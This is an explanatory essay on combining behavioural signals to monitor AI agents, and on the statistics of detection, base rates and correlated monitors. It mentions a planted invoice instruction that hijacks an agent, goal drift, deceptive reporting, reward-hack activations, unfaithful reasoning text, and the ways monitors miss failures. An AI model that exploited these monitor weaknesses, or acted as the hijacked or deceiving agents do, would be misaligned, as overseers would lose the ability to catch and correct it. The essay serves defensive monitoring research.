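# Combining several behavioural signals into one estimate of an AI agent's state: why it is hard

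## Signals, detectors and the state being estimated

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write code, operate web browsers and process documents. An agent can act many times before anyone looks at its work, so operators watch it with automatic monitors. A *signal* is a measured quantity about the agent's behaviour, such as tool errors per step. A *monitor* turns one or more signals into a score or an alarm. *Fusion* combines several signals or monitor scores into one score, probability or alarm. The word comes from engineering, where a navigation system merges satellite fixes with motion-sensor readings to estimate position more accurately than either source can alone.

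Fusion for agents aims to produce a *composite state estimate*, a single number or set of probabilities for which condition the agent is in, such as healthy, drifting or failing. This is a vaguer target than a vehicle's position, which a surveyor can check. Engineers can test each signal separately, but the error rates of the combined estimate are much harder to establish, and it can do worse than the best single signal. Some of the difficulty is statistical, and some arises before the signals are combined, from what they measure and what "state" means.

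A *failing run* is an agent run that contains the fault or misconduct a monitor is meant to catch, and a *healthy run* is one without it. These labels are the ground truth for judging the monitor.

### One run and the signals it leaves

Suppose a company asks an agent to compare forty supplier invoices with its purchase orders and report any overcharges. The agent opens the first invoice, writes some reasoning about which order it belongs to, queries the order database, reads the reply and moves to the next invoice. At step 12 a query returns an error, and the agent tries a different order number. At step 90 it writes a report with a total. The record of the run mixes messages, tool calls and feedback from the environment, as *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes, and often has only one label for the whole run, success or failure, which does not show where any trouble began.

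*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) represents a run as a sequence of steps, each described by a list of numbers $x_t = [e_t; u_t; m_t]$. In the basic version the list has 43 entries, of which 32 summarise the step's text ($e_t$), 4 summarise how uncertain the model's wording was ($u_t$), and 7 record the action ($m_t$), covering its type, how long it took, how much output it produced and whether it hit an error. In a failing run, these numbers start to behave differently after a certain step, called the onset, and the monitor has to work without being given the onset.

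**Action records** take the least computing time to read. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) timed a monitor based mostly on such records at a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds of language-model time. But the monitor missed errors in correctly formatted tool calls. In the paper's test of 374 planted calls that were corrupted but had the correct format, its error check fired on 3.2% of the runs, compared with 3.5% for the same tasks without the corruption. The corrupted calls still ran, so in the invoice task, a query for order 1187 instead of order 1178 returns a valid record of the wrong order.

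**Token uncertainty** is based on the probabilities that a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes text one token at a time. A monitor can log the probability of the token that the model used, or how widely the probability was spread. These probabilities measure how likely the wording is rather than whether the statement is correct, so a sentence that gives the wrong total can still be very likely. To score a whole run, the monitor also has to combine the uncertainty of its steps. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both adding up the uncertainty of all steps and taking the value for the most uncertain step. Ninety slightly uncertain steps produce a large sum but an unremarkable maximum, so the two rules can rank the same pair of runs in opposite orders.

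**Reasoning text** is the easiest signal for a person to read, since many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. Researchers dispute how far that text reflects the computation behind the action. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned the hint in their written reasoning in only 20–30% of cases.

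**Internal activations** are the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to each token. Engineers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict something from them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses two probes before each tool call, one to predict whether the step needs a tool and one to predict how risky the call is, and maps the result to an action such as allow, review or block. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calls activations an appealing source because a probe can reuse computation that the model performs anyway and can raise an alarm before a harmful action is complete. Gao also proves that, because activations are a fixed function of the model's input, an observer with the whole input and unlimited means of analysing it would learn nothing more from them. In practice, though, a small probe may detect what a small text classifier misses.

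*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) studies an activation pattern associated with gaming a scoring rule. It treats the pattern as a description of the model's internal condition, whose meaning for behaviour depends on the actions available and the feedback from the environment. The paper therefore estimates the probability of a risky next action given both the internal signals and that context, rather than treating an activation score as the probability of something going wrong.

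**Ratings by another model** come from a second language model, the judge, which reads a step or a run and gives it a suspicion score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats the judge as a measuring instrument, which raises the questions of whether its scores are stable and whether they track what they are meant to measure. Dubey tested one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 labelled prompts. It caught 55% of the failures and flagged 5% of the healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases where the agent had taken in corrupted content. Dubey's own behavioural monitor caught every case of that corruption on the same data. This is a single-author preprint with mostly artificial failures, so I would not rely on the exact rates, but the two detectors miss different kinds of failure, which is the reason to combine them.

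### What the composite is an estimate of

An operator can count tool errors but has no comparable way to measure "drifting". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social-science term *construct* for a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, researchers cannot measure directly and must infer from observable indicators. An agent's state is a construct in this sense, and the several candidates for that state have little in common.

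The invoice agent may fail at its task by misreading a column and reporting the wrong total. Anyone who knows the correct total can tell whether the agent's total is wrong.

It may drift from its goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, define goal drift as a tendency to deviate from an original objective, and measure it in a simulation where an agent trades stocks under instructions to maximise profit while messages push it towards cutting emissions. Their score at time *t* is

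$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{rival}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where the *B* terms are the money in stocks that fit the goal, the money in stocks that fit the rival goal, and the total budget. An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. The score can return to zero if the agent sells the wrong stocks, whereas the cumulative measure in earlier work kept a memory of past deviations. An agent that strays and comes back is thus healthy at the end by one measure and not by the other. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) separates drift through action (buying the wrong stocks) from drift through inaction (failing to sell them). Even the wording of the task matters. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini failed to follow the goal perfectly under one prompt but did so consistently once the prompt stated that existing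 holdings counted towards the budget. Was the model drifting under the vaguer prompt, or had nobody told it clearly enough what to do?

An outsider may hijack the agent. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes hijacking as an attack in which someone inserts malicious instructions into data that the agent may read. One invoice might contain a line telling the agent to forward the supplier list to an outside address. The agent could obey and still identify every overcharge correctly.

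Finally, the agent may deceive. If it skips twelve invoices and reports that it checked all forty, the false report alone does not establish deception, because the model may have lost count. Summerfield and colleagues make a related objection to research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They argue that the field has a definition but no clear theory of what would count as evidence. If a model follows a second goal after an experimenter's prompt hints that it should, it could be scheming or simply obeying.

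Official documents also distinguish some of these conditions. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists attacks through hostile data, deliberately planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models as separate risks. A composite score of 0.7 that covers all of them is very hard to interpret. Gao requires any claim about a monitor to specify, among other things, its target, the unit on which an alarm counts and how the threshold is set, because changing any of these changes the quantity being studied. The choice of unit needs particular care with agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. For many purposes, therefore, the state is a property of the whole run and cannot be inferred from any single step.

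Then there is the direction of the arrow between state and signals. Research on health questionnaires has a useful distinction here, which *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* sets out. In a *reflective* model a condition exists independently of the measurements and causes them. In a *formative* model the measurements make up the condition, which has no existence apart from them. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* gives the reflective version as

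$$y = \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

where *y* holds the signals, *η* is the hidden state, *Λ* holds the strength with which the state drives each signal, and *ε* is the error of each signal. The usual form assumes that the errors are unrelated once the state is fixed. When that assumption breaks, the signals show *conditional dependence*: they still move together when one looks only at healthy runs, or only at failing runs. Hard invoices could easily cause this. They produce more failed queries, less certain wording and a more suspicious judge, all in runs where nothing is wrong.

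Many composites for agents appear to be formative. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) reduces about fifteen metrics to five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and economic impact. It then computes how far the five scores together lie from their past average, allowing for how they usually vary together. A large distance means that the system is behaving unusually, and possibly unusually well. The distance does not identify a specific condition such as drifting, so its error rate for drifting cannot be measured until someone defines drifting separately and labels runs by that definition. Error rates do exist for a reflective composite, and the problem is to measure them. A purely formative composite has no error rate for the state it defines, so the sensible test is whether it predicts anything an operator cares about.

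### Three levels of fusion

Fusion can take place at three points between the raw record and the final alarm.

Raw signals can go together into one model, which learns how to weigh them. The risk estimate from reward-hack activations, for example, takes activations, uncertainty and context as joint inputs. This approach keeps the most information, including combinations of signals that matter only together. An error, for instance, is more worrying after a delete command than after a search. But the approach needs data in which all the signals appear together. Large groups of numbers can also hide changes in small ones. In Dubey's list of 43 entries, a change confined to the 4 uncertainty entries nearly vanishes when all 43 are averaged. Dubey therefore scores text, uncertainty and action separately and uses the highest score.

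That is already **score** fusion, in which each signal or group first gets its own score. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for agents in finance, offers a simple case. It computes one risk score for the user's request and another for the proposed tool call, and takes the larger:

$$s_t = \max(c^{\text{query}}, c^{\text{tool}})$$

Either a risky request or a risky action is then enough to raise the total. The rule treats a score of 0.6 on one scale as about as bad as 0.6 on the other. In FinHarness, a match with a list of dangerous parameters contributes a fixed 0.85, but the rule does not guarantee that 85% of such calls do harm.

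With **yes/no alarms**, each monitor applies its own threshold, and a rule then raises an alarm if any, all or a majority of the monitors fire. The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, for example, stops the agent at the second tool or format error, or if the answer contains a number that doesn't appear in anything the agent read. Such rules are easy to audit, but they treat a score just over the threshold the same as an extreme one.

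### Error rates and the running example

Take a service with 100,000 agent runs a day, of which 20 are failing. Several signals are available, and each, with its threshold in place, catches 90% of failing runs and flags 1% of healthy ones. The numbers are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. One signal alone gives this daily result:

| | Failing runs | Healthy runs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
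| Alarm | 18 | about 1,000 | about 1,018 |
| No alarm | 2 | about 98,980 | about 98,982 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all runs that are failing, here 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%. The *detection rate* is the share of failing runs that raise an alarm, 18 of 20, or 90%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of healthy runs that raise an alarm, about 1,000 of 99,980, or 1%. These last two rates each come from one column of the table. *Precision*, which comes from the top row, is the share of alarms that come from failing runs, 18 of about 1,018, or roughly 1.8%.

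All of these rates are per run, which is different from a rate per step. Gao calculates that if healthy units face a 5% false-alarm rate at each of ten independent opportunities, 40% of them will have at least one false alarm.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is in a failing run than in a healthy one. For an alarm in the example it is 0.90/0.01 = 90, and for silence it is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. The optimal rule for combining signals uses these ratios. An alarm with a ratio of 90 is strong evidence, but the precision is still only 1.8% because healthy runs outnumber failing ones by about 5,000 to 1.

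To set the threshold, an operator usually starts from a *healthy baseline*, the distribution of signals in healthy runs. Dubey's procedure takes the highest score from each healthy run and, for a false-alarm budget of 1%, sets the threshold so that 99% of those maxima fall below it. The procedure needs no failing runs, but the healthy runs must resemble future traffic, and security teams report trouble defining normal agent behaviour.

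*AUROC*, the summary figure that most papers on monitors report, is the probability that a monitor scores a random failing run above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance. AUROC does not depend on a threshold or a base rate, so it can be high even when most alarms are false. If an alarm counts as a score of 1 and silence as 0, the monitor in the example has an AUROC of 0.945, although more than 98 in 100 of its alarms are wrong.

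*Calibration* is agreement between a stated probability or error rate and the observed frequency. The example's monitor would be badly miscalibrated if it labelled each alarm "90% likely to be failing", whereas "1.8%" would be about right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines calibration separately for steps and for runs. An accurate probability for each step can be a poor guide to the whole run. If each step succeeds 98% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded, and no later step can repair a mistake, a run of 20 steps succeeds only 67% of the time.

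At five minutes per alarm, people would spend about 85 hours a day reading the example's 1,018 alarms to find 18 failing runs. For half the alarms to be genuine at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.018%. Few single signals have a rate that low, and the obvious remedy is to add a second one.

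## The optimal rule for combining signals and the information it needs

With two signals, an operator can raise an alarm when both fire, when either fires, or when a weighted total is high enough. Statisticians have known since 1933 how to choose the best rule when the operator knows how the signals behave in healthy and failing runs.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, distinguished two kinds of mistake, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. They illustrated the trade-off with Laplace's problem of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict a prisoner. A court that requires more votes convicts fewer innocent people but acquits more guilty ones. Neyman and Pearson left that balance to the investigator. Their theorem identifies the test that makes the second mistake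 as rare as possible once the investigator has fixed the rate of the first.

For a monitor, the hypothesis is that the run is healthy. The first mistake is then a false alarm and the second a missed failure. Let $x$ stand for all the signals from one run together, $p_H(x)$ for the probability of that combination in a healthy run, and $p_F(x)$ for its probability in a failing run. The joint likelihood ratio is

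$$L(x) = \frac{p_F(x)}{p_H(x)}$$

Among all rules with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the highest detection rate belongs to the rule that raises an alarm when $L(x) \ge k$, with $k$ set so that a share $\alpha$ of healthy runs reaches it. (With yes/no signals $L$ takes only a few values, so hitting $\alpha$ exactly can require a coin toss for runs right at the threshold.)

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival that has the same false-alarm rate, leaving out the runs that both rules flag. The remaining runs flagged by the likelihood-ratio rule all have $L \ge k$, and those flagged by the rival all have $L < k$. Since the false-alarm rates match, both remainders contain the same share $\delta$ of all healthy runs. The likelihood-ratio rule's remainder therefore contains a share of at least $k\delta$ of the failing runs, and the rival's contains at most $k\delta$, so the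 rival cannot catch more of the failing runs.

A rule that looks reasonable can still perform noticeably worse than the best one. Neyman and Pearson compared two tests for whether measurements vary more than they should, using five measurements, a known average and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best test measures the spread around the known average, while the other uses the sample's own average and so ignores the known one. When the true standard deviation was double the supposed one, the best test missed the excess variation 42% of the time and the other test missed it 49% of the time.

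The guarantee covers long-run error rates. Neyman and Pearson described their tests as rules of behaviour that keep an investigator from being wrong too often, and they denied that such a rule can show whether a particular hypothesis is true. A monitor built this way has a known false-alarm rate, but converting its output into the probability that a particular run is failing also requires the base rate of failure.

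The lemma also assumes a single, fully specified alternative to "healthy". Neyman and Pearson illustrated a case in which two alternatives had different best alarm regions. The same problem arises with agents, because "failing" covers several conditions. At the rates Dubey measured for a judge model, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 20 for goal drift and only 3.6 for corrupted content. An operator who wants one alarm for both has to use a mixture, $p_F(x) = \sum_j q_j\,p_j(x)$, where $q_j$ is the share of failing runs that fail in way $j$. The best rule then depends on these shares, which can change.

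### Independent signals and the Chair–Varshney rule

Measuring a joint distribution is hard work, and independence removes most of it. If the signals are independent among healthy runs, and also independent among failing runs, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities. The likelihood ratios then multiply and their logarithms add:

$$\ln L(x) = \sum_i \ln L_i(x_i)$$

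An engineer can test each signal separately, convert its reading into a log likelihood ratio, and add the ratios, provided the signals are independent among failing runs and among healthy runs. Useful signals will always be correlated across all runs, because a failure changes them all.

Chair and Varshney worked out the yes/no version in 1986 for networks of sensors. Sending raw measurements costs a small sensor power and bandwidth, so each one sends only its own verdict to a central receiver. Let $d_i$ be the detection rate of monitor $i$ and $f_i$ its false-alarm rate, and let $u_i$ equal 1 if it raised an alarm and 0 if it stayed silent. Writing $\pi$ for the base rate, $C_{\text{alarm}}$ for the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\text{miss}}$ for the cost of a missed failure, the rule is to raise the combined alarm when

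$$\sum_i \left[\, u_i \ln\frac{d_i}{f_i} + (1-u_i)\ln\frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i} \right] \;\ge\; \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \ln\frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The left side is the total evidence. An alarm adds to it and a silence subtracts from it. As *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) points out, more reliable sensors get larger weights. A monitor that raises an alarm equally often in healthy and failing runs gets a weight of zero.

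The right side follows from comparing expected costs. Staying silent costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ if the run is failing, and raising an alarm costs $C_{\text{alarm}}$ if it is healthy. An alarm has the lower expected cost when the odds of failure exceed $C_{\text{alarm}}/C_{\text{miss}}$. Those odds equal $L(x)$ times the prior odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists the three kinds of input the formula needs: the performance of each sensor, the prior probabilities of the system's state, and the costs.

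Researchers have applied the rule to behaviour as well as to radio signals. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015) uses it to decide whether the person holding a phone is its owner. Four detectors, for writing style, choice of apps, browsing and location, each give a yes or no, and the rule merges these into one decision. The paper also notes that the designs of the detectors and the fusion step depend on each other. The threshold that suits a detector used alone is generally not the one that suits it when its output is combined with others.

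### Two alarms in the running example

In the service with 100,000 runs a day, each signal catches 90% of the 20 failing runs and flags 1% of the healthy ones. Suppose the operator has two such signals and they are independent within each group. A day's runs then divide as follows:

| | Failing runs | Healthy runs | Likelihood ratio | Share failing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both alarm | 16.2 | about 10 | 8,100 | 62% |
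| One alarms | 3.6 | about 1,980 | 9.1 | 0.18% |
| Neither alarms | 0.2 | about 97,990 | 0.01 | 0.0002% |

Two alarms together have a likelihood ratio of 90 × 90 = 8,100, enough to outweigh prior odds of about 1 to 5,000. If the operator requires both alarms, people read 26 cases a day, about 62% of them real. Reading them takes a little over two hours, compared with 85 hours for one signal alone, but the detection rate falls from 90% to 81%. If the operator accepts either alarm, detection rises to 99%, but healthy runs produce about 1,990 false alarms and precision falls to 1%, about half that of one signal.

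In the Chair–Varshney formula, each alarm adds 4.5 and each silence subtracts 2.3. If a missed failure and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 8.5. Two alarms total 9.0, which passes the threshold, but one alarm and one silence total only 2.2. A single alarm would justify interrupting someone only if a missed failure were at least about 550 times as bad as a false alarm. Such a ratio is quite possible for an agent that can move money or delete records.

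With only two yes/no alarms, requiring both to fire reduces false alarms but misses more failing runs, while accepting either does the opposite. With three independent alarms, requiring any two to fire beats the single signal on both error rates, as the service catches 19.4 of its 20 failing runs and flags about 30 healthy ones. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) found in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* that a system of three or more sensors can outperform its most reliable member even when the sensors transmit only their decisions.

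Yes/no alarms still discard information. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) stress in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that the Chair–Varshney rule is optimal only for the information that survives in the decisions. It does not match a detector that has the original measurements. To estimate the loss in the running example, suppose each alarm comes from a score that follows a bell curve in healthy runs and another of the same width in failing runs. To catch 90% of failing runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the centres of the two curves must lie 3.6 standard deviations apart. For two independent scores, the optimal statistic is their sum, which increases the separation by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ to 5.1 standard deviations. A threshold on the sum that catches the same 16.2 failing runs gives about 1.2 false alarms a day, compared with 10 when both alarms are required.

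One compromise is to send a few extra bits about the quality of each decision. Thomopoulos and colleagues found that this brought performance close to that of a centre with access to all the data.

These figures depend on the signals being independent, and they get much worse when hard but healthy tasks set off both alarms at once.

### The base rate sets the standard

Computer security researchers faced the problem of rare failures long before anyone monitored language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each appearing in ten records, so the share of records belonging to an intrusion is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

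From these figures he calculated precision for several detectors:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Precision barely changes when the detection rate drops by almost a third, but it falls sharply when false alarms rise a hundredfold. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms rather than how well it recognises intrusions. He also cited studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. At this base rate, a record that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless however good the detector is, since even a detector that never fired would be right about 99.998% of the records.

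Axelsson then compared his requirement with the published test results of the time. The anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, and some were a thousand times too high. A few other systems came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted that results from one test environment would carry over to real networks.

His base rate was a stated assumption, and it depends on the unit of counting, since an intruder who uses a stolen account for a week touches far more than ten records. But the argument does not depend on his exact numbers. At his base rate, the running example would have 2 failing runs in 100,000 instead of 20, and the pair of alarms would be right only 14% of the time, down from 62%, even though neither signal has changed. Adding a third independent alarm and requiring all three would bring precision back up to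 about 94%. This is why fusion is so attractive when failures are rare, and why it matters so much whether the signals really are independent.

### How a weak signal can harm a strong one

Adding a second test can make decisions less accurate. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* gives an example from identity checks. A weak test wrongly accepts 1 impostor in 100 and wrongly rejects 1 genuine person in 100. A strong test makes each mistake once in 1,000. The two tests are independent, and 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine people take both.

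| | False accepts | False rejects | Total errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak test alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Strong test alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Accept if either test is passed | 1,099 | 1 | 1,100 |
| Accept only if both are passed | 1 | 1,099 | 1,100 |

Either way of combining them makes 5.5 times as many errors as the strong test alone. Accepting people who pass either test admits all 1,000 impostors whom the weak test wrongly accepts, plus 99 whom only the strong test accepts. Requiring people to pass both tests rejects all 1,000 genuine people whom the weak test wrongly rejects, plus 99 whom only the strong test rejects. Each rule nearly eliminates one kind of error, which was already rare, but makes the other kind slightly more common than it is with the weak test alone.

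Daugman recommends changing the weak test's threshold before combining the tests. If passing either test is enough, he says the weak test's false-accept rate must be below twice the strong test's error rate. His own formulas give a stricter limit if we simply count errors. The combination then makes fewer errors than the strong test alone only if the weak test's false-accept rate is below roughly the strong test's error rate, which is 1 in 1,000 here.

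Chair–Varshney weights avoid the harm without changing any threshold. A pass or a fail has a weight of 6.9 on the strong test and 4.6 on the weak one. If impostors and genuine people are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the combined decision follows the strong test whenever the two disagree. The total therefore stays at 200 errors, the same as with the strong test alone.

The optimal formula gives this protection only if the error rates are correct. Suppose the engineer believes the weak test errs only once in 10,000 cases, perhaps because the trial used unusually clear recordings. The weak test then gets a weight of 9.2 and decides every disagreement. The system makes 2,000 errors, ten times as many as the strong test alone and nearly twice as many as the crude either/or rules.

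Fusion can work very well when engineers have good data on each test. In a study of fingerprint and face recognition, NIST compared eight ways of combining scores. Multiplying likelihood ratios and fitting a logistic regression (a weighted sum of scores, with weights learned from labelled cases) worked best. Combining one fingerprint with a face image cut false rejections by 64–85% while the false-accept rate stayed at 1 in 10,000. These systems used graded scores, whereas Daugman's example has only passes and fails. Biometric engineers can also collect as many known matches and mismatches as the budget allows, but operators of AI agents have no comparable supply of known failing runs.

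### Why averaging probabilities fails

Averaging the failure probabilities reported by several monitors is not a safe way to combine them, even if each monitor is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, as long as more than one of them has nonzero weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too far from 0 and 1.

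Suppose half of 1,000 test runs fail, and two monitors each judge runs correctly 80% of the time. Their judgements are independent among the failing runs and among the passing runs. Each monitor reports an 80% chance of failure for a run it flags and a 20% chance otherwise, and both figures are correct for that monitor taken alone.

| Reports | Runs | Average report | Actually failing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
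| 80% and 80% | 340 | 80% | 94% |
| 80% and 20% | 320 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 340 | 20% | 6% |

The average is not extreme enough at either end. Two independent signals that both raise suspicion are stronger evidence than one, but an average can never be higher than the highest individual estimate.

The result does not depend on independence, which a little algebra makes clear. Let $Y$ be 1 for a failing run and 0 for a healthy one, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be calibrated forecasts, and let $\bar p = w p_1 + (1-w) p_2$. Calibration means that $E[p_i Y] = E[p_i^2]$ for each forecast. Substituting this gives

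$$E[\bar p\,(Y - \bar p)] = w(1-w)\,E[(p_1 - p_2)^2]$$

If $\bar p$ were calibrated, the left side would be zero. But the right side is positive whenever both forecasts have some weight and they sometimes differ, so in that case $\bar p$ is not calibrated. The positive sign means that, on the whole, failures are more common than $\bar p$ implies when it is high, and less common when it is low.

When failures are rare, the average can be far from the true probability. In the running example, each calibrated monitor labels its alarms "1.8% likely to be failing". When both monitors fire, the average is still 1.8%, but the true probability is 62%. If the monitors are independent, the correct method is to multiply the prior odds by both likelihood ratios, which again requires the base rate.

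Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to recalibrate the average. They pass it through an adjustable curve, the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution:

$$p^* = B_{\alpha,\beta}\big(w p_1 + (1-w) p_2\big)$$

They fit the weight and the two shape parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to past forecasts and outcomes. In the 1,000-run case, equal weights with $\alpha = \beta = 3$ work almost perfectly. The curve maps 80% to 94.2% and 20% to 5.8%, and leaves 50% unchanged. A follow-up, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), extends the approach from yes/no events to forecasts of quantities and tests it on daily temperatures in Seattle and returns on the S&P 500.

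The right curve depends on how much the forecasts overlap. If the second monitor were a copy of the first, an average of 80% would already be correct, and the same curve would wrongly raise it to 94%. Choosing the right curve requires labelled outcomes. Experiments on AI monitors have also found scores that are miscalibrated even before they are combined.

### What the operator has to supply

The optimal rule takes a few lines of code. Its inputs are much harder to come by.

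The optimal rule uses the joint distribution of the alarms in healthy runs and in failing runs. With $n$ yes/no alarms there are $2^n$ combinations, so the operator needs $2^n - 1$ frequencies for each kind of run, which is 31 for five alarms and 1,023 for ten. If the alarms were independent, five and ten frequencies would be enough. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair–Varshney rule to dependent alarms, but the extended rule uses the correlations among every pair, triple and larger group of alarms, measured separately for each kind of run.

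Even the simplest of these numbers takes a lot of data to estimate. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 known failing runs, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. In the example, a full day of labelled healthy runs would contain only about ten cases where both alarms go off together, so the true rate of these joint false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly double the observed rate.

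*Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* estimates these rates without labels, because they are often unavailable in practice. For each detector, it uses the combined decision of all the others as the reference and counts how often the detector agrees or disagrees with it. If all the other detectors miss a failure, the method therefore counts that run as healthy.

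An operator needs the **base rate** to calculate a probability or a precision, but not to get the best detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, because the lemma's ranking of runs is the same at any base rate. In a test set with equal numbers of healthy and failing runs, the two alarms from the running example would be right 99.99% of the time, compared with 62% in the service. The operator cannot learn the service's base rate by counting alarms, because the count leaves out failures that the monitors miss.

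**The harm from errors.** Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to judge how harmful each type of error is, and choosing a false-alarm rate makes that judgement implicitly. The choice is harder when one alarm covers several kinds of failure. An invoice agent that reports a wrong total does less harm than one that sends the supplier list to an outsider. To minimise expected harm, the operator has to multiply the probability of each kind of failure by the harm it would do, then add the results. The total ranks runs by expected harm rather than by the probability that they are failing.

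## How dependence between signals undermines the combined result

The pair of alarms in the running example reached 62% precision because the two signals rarely made the same mistake. Each flagged about 1,000 healthy runs a day, but they had only about 10 of those runs in common. Now suppose they had half of them in common. Each signal would still catch 90% of failing runs and flag 1% of healthy ones, so testing either signal alone would give the same result as before.

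| | Failing runs | Healthy runs if independent | Healthy runs if half are shared | Share failing if half are shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both alarm | 16.2 | about 10 | about 500 | 3% |
| One alarms | 3.6 | about 1,980 | about 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Neither alarms | 0.2 | about 97,990 | about 98,480 | 0.0002% |

Once one signal has fired, the other also fires in 90% of failing runs and 50% of healthy ones, so the second alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8 instead of the 90 it would if the signals were independent. This lowers the likelihood ratio of two alarms from 8,100 to 162. If the operator requires both alarms, people read about 516 cases a day instead of 26, and only 3% of them are real failures. The Chair–Varshney formula uses only the rates of the separate signals, so it still gives two alarms a total of 9.0, above the threshold of 8.5, but the correct total is 5.1. A system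 that uses the formula would report a 62% chance of failure for these cases, when the true chance is 3%.

An ordinary cause can produce this much overlap. Suppose 2,000 of the day's healthy runs involve badly scanned invoices, and each signal fires on a random half of those and on no other healthy run. Each signal then flags 1,000 healthy runs, and the two share 500. The signals are independent among the bad scans, so the dependence comes entirely from mixing easy and hard work. A third signal of the same kind would only halve the shared false alarms to 250, whereas an independent one would divide them by 100. An operator who recorded scan quality could treat the two groups separately. An alarm on a clean invoice would then be conclusive, while two alarms on a bad scan would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3.

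Much smaller overlaps also reduce precision when failures are rare. Precision falls to 50% if the signals share 16 false alarms a day instead of 10. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.006 between the two alarms in healthy runs, which few validation studies could detect.

### Averages and totals of correlated scores

Graded scores have the same weakness. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be signals with variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of their average:

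$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

Averaging ten independent signals would reduce the variance to a tenth of a single signal's variance, $\sigma^2$. If every pair of signals has a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, averaging ten reduces it only to $0.37\sigma^2$, about as much as averaging 2.7 independent signals would. A hundred such signals are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because averaging cancels only the errors specific to each signal, and the errors they all share keep the variance from falling below $\rho\sigma^2$.

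In the graded version of the running example, the sum of two independent scores separated healthy from failing runs by 5.1 standard deviations. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the separation falls to 4.2. A threshold that catches the same 16.2 failing runs then produces about 50 false alarms a day instead of 1.2, even though the operator knew the correlation and accounted for it when setting the threshold.

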